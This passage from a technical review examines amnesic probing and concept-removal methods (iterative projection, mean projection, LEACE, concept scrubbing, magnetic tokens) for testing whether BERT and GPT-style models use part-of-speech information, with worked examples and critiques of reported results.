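6. As a second control, attach the correct tags to the stripped vectors, retrain the output step, and check whether accuracy recovers.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove information such as gender from word vectors. To delete a direction $\mathbf{w}$ of length one from a hidden vector $\mathbf{h}$, one computes

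$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{w})\,\mathbf{w}$$

which makes $\mathbf{h}' \cdot \mathbf{w}$ zero.

In a made-up example with two coordinates, the average verb is at (1, 1) and the average noun is at (−1, −1). The second coordinate varies much more from word to word because it also carries other information. One verb is at (1, 5). A probe will rely mainly on the steadier first coordinate. If it uses only that one, deleting its direction moves the verb to (0, 5). A new probe can still beat chance using the second coordinate, which is higher for verbs on average. Deleting that direction too moves the verb to (0, 0), which removes all other information about the word along with its part of speech.

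These are the results for BERT, in per cent where they are accuracies:

| | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tags | 45 | 12 |
| Directions deleted, out of 768 | 585 | 264 |
| POS probe, original vectors | 89.50 | 92.34 |
| Word prediction, original vectors | 94.12 | 94.12 |
| Word prediction, random directions deleted | 56.47 | 89.65 |
| Word prediction, tag directions deleted | 12.31 | 61.92 |
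| Word prediction, tags given back | 92.68 | 97.26 |

BERT's accuracy at predicting words started at 94% because the words were visible in the input and it mostly had to reproduce them. With each word masked, accuracy started at 56.98%. Deleting information about coarse part-of-speech tags then lowered it to 33.28%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 54.55%.

The evidence is clearer for the coarse tags. Removing information about them lowered performance by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than five. Removing information about the fine tags lowered performance by 82 points, but removing random directions in that test lowered it by 38.

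The recovery in the last row may not come entirely from the tags, because retraining the output step could repair some of the damage without them. Elazar and colleagues did not report results for retraining without tags. They found that adding the properties' labels to intact vectors and retraining raised accuracy three to four points above the original, so full recovery would mean an accuracy of about 97–98%. The coarse tags reach that level, and the fine tags fall about five points short.

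### Which predictions change

The damage was very uneven. This table shows word-prediction accuracy for some of the coarse tags when a mask hid the word:

| Tag of the hidden word | Original | Random directions deleted | Tag directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 96.4 | 95.7 | 18.7 |
| Determiner | 82.3 | 83.5 | 16.6 |
| Conjunction | 78.0 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| Adposition | 73.8 | 72.2 | 37.9 |
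| Verb | 46.7 | 44.9 | 35.0 |
| Noun | 42.9 | 38.9 | 34.3 |

After part-of-speech information was removed, BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, a tagger labelled 200 of BERT's predictions as nouns or verbs before the removal and 3,982 after it. This is better evidence than the overall accuracy because the new errors are words of the wrong part of speech.

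As with outlier dimensions, word frequency could still explain part of the effect, because a model that had lost its bias towards common words would make similar mistakes.

Elazar and colleagues ran the same test for four other properties and found almost no correlation (0.085) between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from deleting it. For example, probes recovered the starts and ends of phrases from a layer with 83–85% accuracy, but the next step did not use this information, since deleting it did not hurt word prediction at all.

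Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, though. Ranking the properties by lost accuracy also gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions deleted, from 738 for dependency labels to 22 for the ends of phrases. Elazar and colleagues therefore decline to say which property matters most.

### Deleting tags at one layer

They also deleted the coarse tags after a single layer and let the remaining layers run. When the words were visible, deletion did the most harm at layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41 points. When the words were masked, the tags mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, BERT's last layer.

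When the words were visible, probes on later layers showed that tagging accuracy recovered to 6 to 13 points below its usual level after a deletion in the first seven layers, but stayed 17 to 46 points below after a deletion in a higher layer. Early deletions may therefore be harmless because BERT can recover the tag from the word's identity, while a deletion at layer 11 leaves almost no layers in which to do so.

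When the input word was masked, hiding which word it was, removing part-of-speech information at layer 2 left later layers with a tagging accuracy of 33–42%. Always guessing the most common tag would score 32%.

A probe could recover the coarse tags of visible words with over 80% accuracy at every layer, so layer 11 would not stand out on an accuracy curve. It does stand out on a removal chart, but a tall bar there can mean that later steps rely heavily on the tags, that they cannot rebuild them, or both. The peak at layer 11 conflicts with the pipeline claim, but when the words are masked, the peak moves to layer 3, which fits the claim fairly well.

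### Too much deleted, and too little

Repeated projection can delete more than part-of-speech information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use features that merely correlate with a property, even if the property's own features separate the classes perfectly. Their proof covers probes trained to maximise the gap between two classes. Tilting such a probe's direction towards a correlated feature can widen the gap. Deleting the tilted direction then damages the correlated feature too, and enough rounds of deletion may leave nothing in the vector.

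In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, a method meant to remove a property could lower the accuracy of a classifier that did not use that property. They name amnesic probing as one of the methods affected by this problem.

The projection also leaves some information behind, because it removes only what a linear probe can find. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%. BERT's layers are also non-linear, so they may be able to use part-of-speech information that a linear probe can't find.

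Deleting random directions is a weak control for the first problem, since a random direction is unlikely to line up with word identity or frequency. The appendix to *Amnesic Probing* has a stricter control, which deletes the directions that predict Hewitt and Liang's random labels. This control is demanding because it removes word identity, which BERT needs for its task, though Elazar and colleagues consider it unsuitable for the same reason. In masked text, it did more harm than deleting random directions, but less than deleting the tags.

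### Mean projection and LEACE

Newer methods remove the same information with far fewer deletions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. For two classes, it subtracts one class's average vector from the other's and deletes only the resulting direction. For gender in word vectors, one such projection achieved what took iterative projection 10 to 15 rounds. Adding random projections afterwards reproduced iterative projection's other effects on the vectors, so many of that method's later rounds probably work much like random deletions.

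Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a linear probe can do no better than a fixed guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. The proof that equal averages are enough is short. A linear probe's scores for the average noun are the average of its scores for all nouns. The usual training losses are convex, so the probe's average loss on nouns is at least its loss on the average noun. If all the classes share one average, the probe's loss is therefore at least as high as if it gave every word the same scores.

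Their own method, also called LEACE, equalises the averages while changing the vectors as little as possible:

$$r(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} - W^{+} P\, W (\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}})$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix $W$ rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the tags, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

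The verb at (1, 5) shows the difference. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, and that among words with the same tag, the two coordinates vary independently and the second has nine times the variance of the first.

| Method | Directions deleted | The verb (1, 5) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 2 | (0, 0) |
| Mean projection | 1 | (−2, 2) |
| LEACE | 1 | (−0.4, 3.6) |

Mean projection and LEACE both change the vector (1, 5) by subtracting a multiple of (1, 1), the direction in which the averages differ. Mean projection weights the coordinates equally, so the multiple is (1 + 5) / 2 = 3. LEACE weights them by how reliably they indicate the tag, here 0.9 and 0.1, so the multiple is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. LEACE therefore leaves more of the 5 (3.6 rather than 2), most of which was unrelated to the tag.

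Neither method can separate part of speech from properties that correlate with it. For example, if determiners are more frequent than nouns and the vectors encode frequency, making the two classes' average vectors equal also removes the average difference in encoded frequency.

### The 2025 rerun

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table shows word-prediction accuracy with the words visible. The original vectors again score 94.12%. Each random control deletes as many directions as the method beside it.

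| Method | Fine tags deleted | Random control | Coarse tags deleted | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 14.6 | 4.86 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 65.39 | 93.85 | 86.87 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 70.96 | 94.01 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

With iterative projection, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting information about fine-grained part-of-speech tags, the reverse of the 2021 result. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that the original method cannot show that BERT uses these tags.

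The control probably caused the reversal, because it deleted the same number of directions as the probes but removed more dimensions. Their run deleted 765 directions, against 585 in the original. The probes' directions overlapped, so deleting them lowered the number of independent dimensions in the data by only 617, from 739 to 122. Random directions hardly ever overlap in this way, so deleting 765 of them leaves about three of BERT's 768 dimensions, too few for any model to predict words from.

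Mean projection and LEACE avoid the problem because they delete only 45 directions for the fine tags and 12 for the coarse ones. Deleting as many random directions lowers performance by less than half a point, while deleting the tag directions lowers it by 23 to 29 points for the fine tags and 4 to 7 for the coarse ones. Part of speech therefore still has an effect, but a much smaller one than in the original study, where the drops were 82 and 32 points.

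Relative to the starting accuracy, the effect is larger when BERT predicts a masked word. Removing information about the coarse tags lowers accuracy from 56.98% to 48.56% with mean projection and to 50.44% with LEACE. Removing information about the fine tags lowers it to 34.20% with mean projection and to 37.60% with LEACE. Accuracy stays above 56.5% in all the random controls.

Accuracy again falls most on function words. With both newer methods, it drops by 68 points on determiners but does not change on verbs. Some categories seem to contain only a few words (the figures for conjunctions are all multiples of 20%), so only the large differences are meaningful. The main results also come from a single run, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results from other runs.

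It is not obvious why the fine tags matter so much more than the coarse ones. The fine tags also mark tense and number, which BERT needs to choose between "walk" and "walked", so some of the extra damage probably comes from losing inflection rather than part of speech in the narrow sense. Deleting more directions may also do more harm, but the random controls suggest that this explains little of the difference.

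The newer method also changes the chart of effects by layer. *LEACE* repeats the single-layer deletions in BERT with visible words and coarse tags. Iterative projection removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17, had little effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. *Amnesic Probing* also found a peak at layer 11, but it used iterative projection. Two runs of the older method therefore put the peak five layers apart, which is a good reason not to rely on it for such charts. The later peak could still occur because few layers remain in which the model can rebuild the tags.

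### Deleting tags at every layer

Deleting the tags again at each layer can stop a model from rebuilding them, a method *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The deletions have to be fitted in order, starting from the first layer, because each one changes the vectors that later layers receive. Belrose and colleagues applied concept scrubbing to GPT-style models, using tags from spaCy. The table shows how many bits each model needs per byte of text; lower is better. The last column is for a model that predicts tokens from their overall frequency, ignoring context.

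| Model | Original | Random directions | Tags deleted | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech, and the contrast with random directions supports that. But after scrubbing, the two largest Pythia models predict worse than a model that ignores context altogether. Removing part-of-speech information should not remove information about which words are common, so the scrubbing must have disrupted these models in other ways too. The size of the increase therefore does not measure how much part of speech contributes. It also depends on the method. An older method that also blocks every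 linear probe raised LLaMA-7B to 3.24 bits.

### Vectors that no sentence produces

Even a perfectly targeted deletion creates vectors that a model would never compute by itself. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about grammatical number. Replacing "boy" with "boys" changes the noun's number, but no English noun lacks number altogether. Every word also has a part of speech, so it is unclear what BERT should predict from a vector that lacks one.

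Canby and colleagues tested several ways of editing grammatical number in BERT. Separate probes checked whether an edit had its intended effect and whether it left another noun's number unchanged. On a combined score from 0 to 1, iterative projection scored 0.46 at the last layer. A method that used the same kind of probes to push vectors to the opposite number scored 0.83. They did not test LEACE or part of speech. They acknowledge that their checking probes had never been trained on vectors with number removed, which could lower the scores of all deletion methods.

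Barez and colleagues explain that deleting information tests whether a model needs it, while patching in a different value tests whether that information is enough to produce the behaviour.

It is also possible to test a model without creating unnatural vectors. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, leave the hidden vectors as they are and compute the gradient of the next-word loss with respect to them. They measure what share of the squared gradient falls within the directions of a POS probe, and do the same for a probe trained on random labels. If both probes have the same number of directions, their measure, Concept Energy, comes down to

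$$\text{Concept Energy} = \log_2 \frac{\text{share in the POS directions}}{\text{share in the random-label directions}}$$

Shares of 3% and 1.5%, for instance, would give a value of 1.

In Pythia-1B, the value for part of speech peaked early in training, then declined but stayed positive through the last of 143,000 steps. The model's predictions are therefore more sensitive to small changes along the tag directions than along directions that only identify words. This result supports the removal experiments without sharing their main weakness. However, it covers only very small changes and doesn't show which predictions would change.

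### Magnetic tokens

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn delete whole tokens instead of directions, choosing them by a geometric property they call magnetism. To test whether a token is a magnet at some layer, they take the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector of every token in the text, and fit a straight line that predicts each vector's length from its cosine. The strength of the magnet is $R^2$, the share of the variation in length that the line explains. The magnet is "repelling" if the line slopes downwards, meaning that vectors pointing the same way as the magnet's tend to be shorter, and "attracting" if it slopes upwards.

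Here are made-up values for "The dog chased cats", with "The" as the candidate:

| Token | Cosine with "The" | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1.0 | 4 |
| dog | 0.6 | 8 |
| chased | 0.4 | 7 |
| cats | 0.2 | 9 |

The line slopes downwards with an $R^2$ of 0.82, which makes "The" a strong repelling magnet, but much of this result comes from the first row, where "The" is compared with itself. Without that row, $R^2$ drops to 0.25. A token's cosine with itself is always 1, so a token with a short vector tends to look repelling. This effect is small in a text of 200 words but could be considerable in a short sentence.

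Liu and colleagues found that repelling magnets in the early layers were mostly function words, across 100 paragraphs and five models, including BERT and Llama 3.2. The correlation between magnetism and whether a word was a function or content word was as high as 0.8. Vardhan and Teja (2026) provide some independent evidence that vector length matters for grammar in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*. They made equally large changes to the lengths and directions of vectors in Pythia models. Changing the lengths lowered accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20.4%, while changing the directions lowered it by only 1.6% but did far more harm to word prediction overall.

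To test whether magnets matter, Liu and colleagues trained one BERT model to tag parts of speech and another to classify the sentiment of sentences. They then replaced the vectors of strong magnets ($R^2$ above 0.5) with zeros, using repelling magnets in the first three layers and attracting magnets in layers 10 to 12. As a control, they zeroed the vectors of an equal number of random tokens.

| Layer | Tagging, random tokens | Tagging, magnets | Sentiment, random tokens | Sentiment, magnets |
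|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 6.8 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 83.8 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 85.1 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| 12 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 69.6 |

The paper concludes that early magnets are crucial for syntax and late ones for meaning. The fall to 6.8% is striking, but several features of the experiment weaken that conclusion.

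The paper has probably swapped the unmodified models' scores, which it reports as 91.5% on tagging and 94.9% on sentiment. As reported, zeroing random tokens at layers 10 and 11 would improve tagging by more than three points. If the scores are swapped, tagging starts at 94.9%, and neither kind of deletion changed it at these layers. Such exact agreement suggests that hardly any tokens passed the threshold there. The experiment would then have removed almost nothing, so the unchanged scores would not show whether late layers matter for tagging.

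Zeroing a vector in an early layer deletes the word as well as its magnetism. After one layer, little information about "the" has reached other positions, so the tagger has to label the sentence almost as if its function words were blank. These words are some of the best clues to their neighbours' tags ("the" before "fish" means that "fish" is a noun), so a tagger would need them whether or not they were magnets. The random control does not address this, since many of its tokens are nouns and verbs.

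Some of the zeroed tokens may not be words, because the calculation includes BERT's special markers, which act as attention sinks. If the markers are often strong magnets, the experiment zeroes them much more often than the random control does. The sentiment result at layer 12 suggests that this happens. BERT classifiers normally read only the marker at the start of the text, so zeroing any other token after the last layer could not change the answer. If this classifier works in the usual way, the drop to 69.6% must come from sentences in which the starting marker was zeroed, which would make it a trivial result and no evidence about meaning.

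A similar argument suggests that the tagging score includes zeroed words. A tagger normally labels each word from its own final vector, so zeroing a word after layer 12 can change only that word's label. If zeroed words were excluded from the score, accuracy would not have changed, but it fell in both conditions. Liu and colleagues chose not to zero tokens in their question-answering experiment because a model cannot find an answer that has been deleted. The same objection applies to scoring a tagger on deleted words.

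It does not explain the whole difference at layer 1, though. Zeroing the same number of random tokens left 74% of the tags correct, so a score of 6.8% means that most of the remaining words also got the wrong tag. Either the selected tokens contain something that affects how their neighbours are tagged, or zeroing them disrupts the model generally. General disruption is a real possibility, because BERT rescales the vectors at every layer and would not normally produce an all-zero vector.

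A better test would leave the special markers alone, replace each selected vector with an average vector instead of zeros, and score only the untouched words. Function words that are not strong magnets would be the control. If deleting "the" did much more harm where it was a magnet than where it was not, that would considerably strengthen the case for magnetism.
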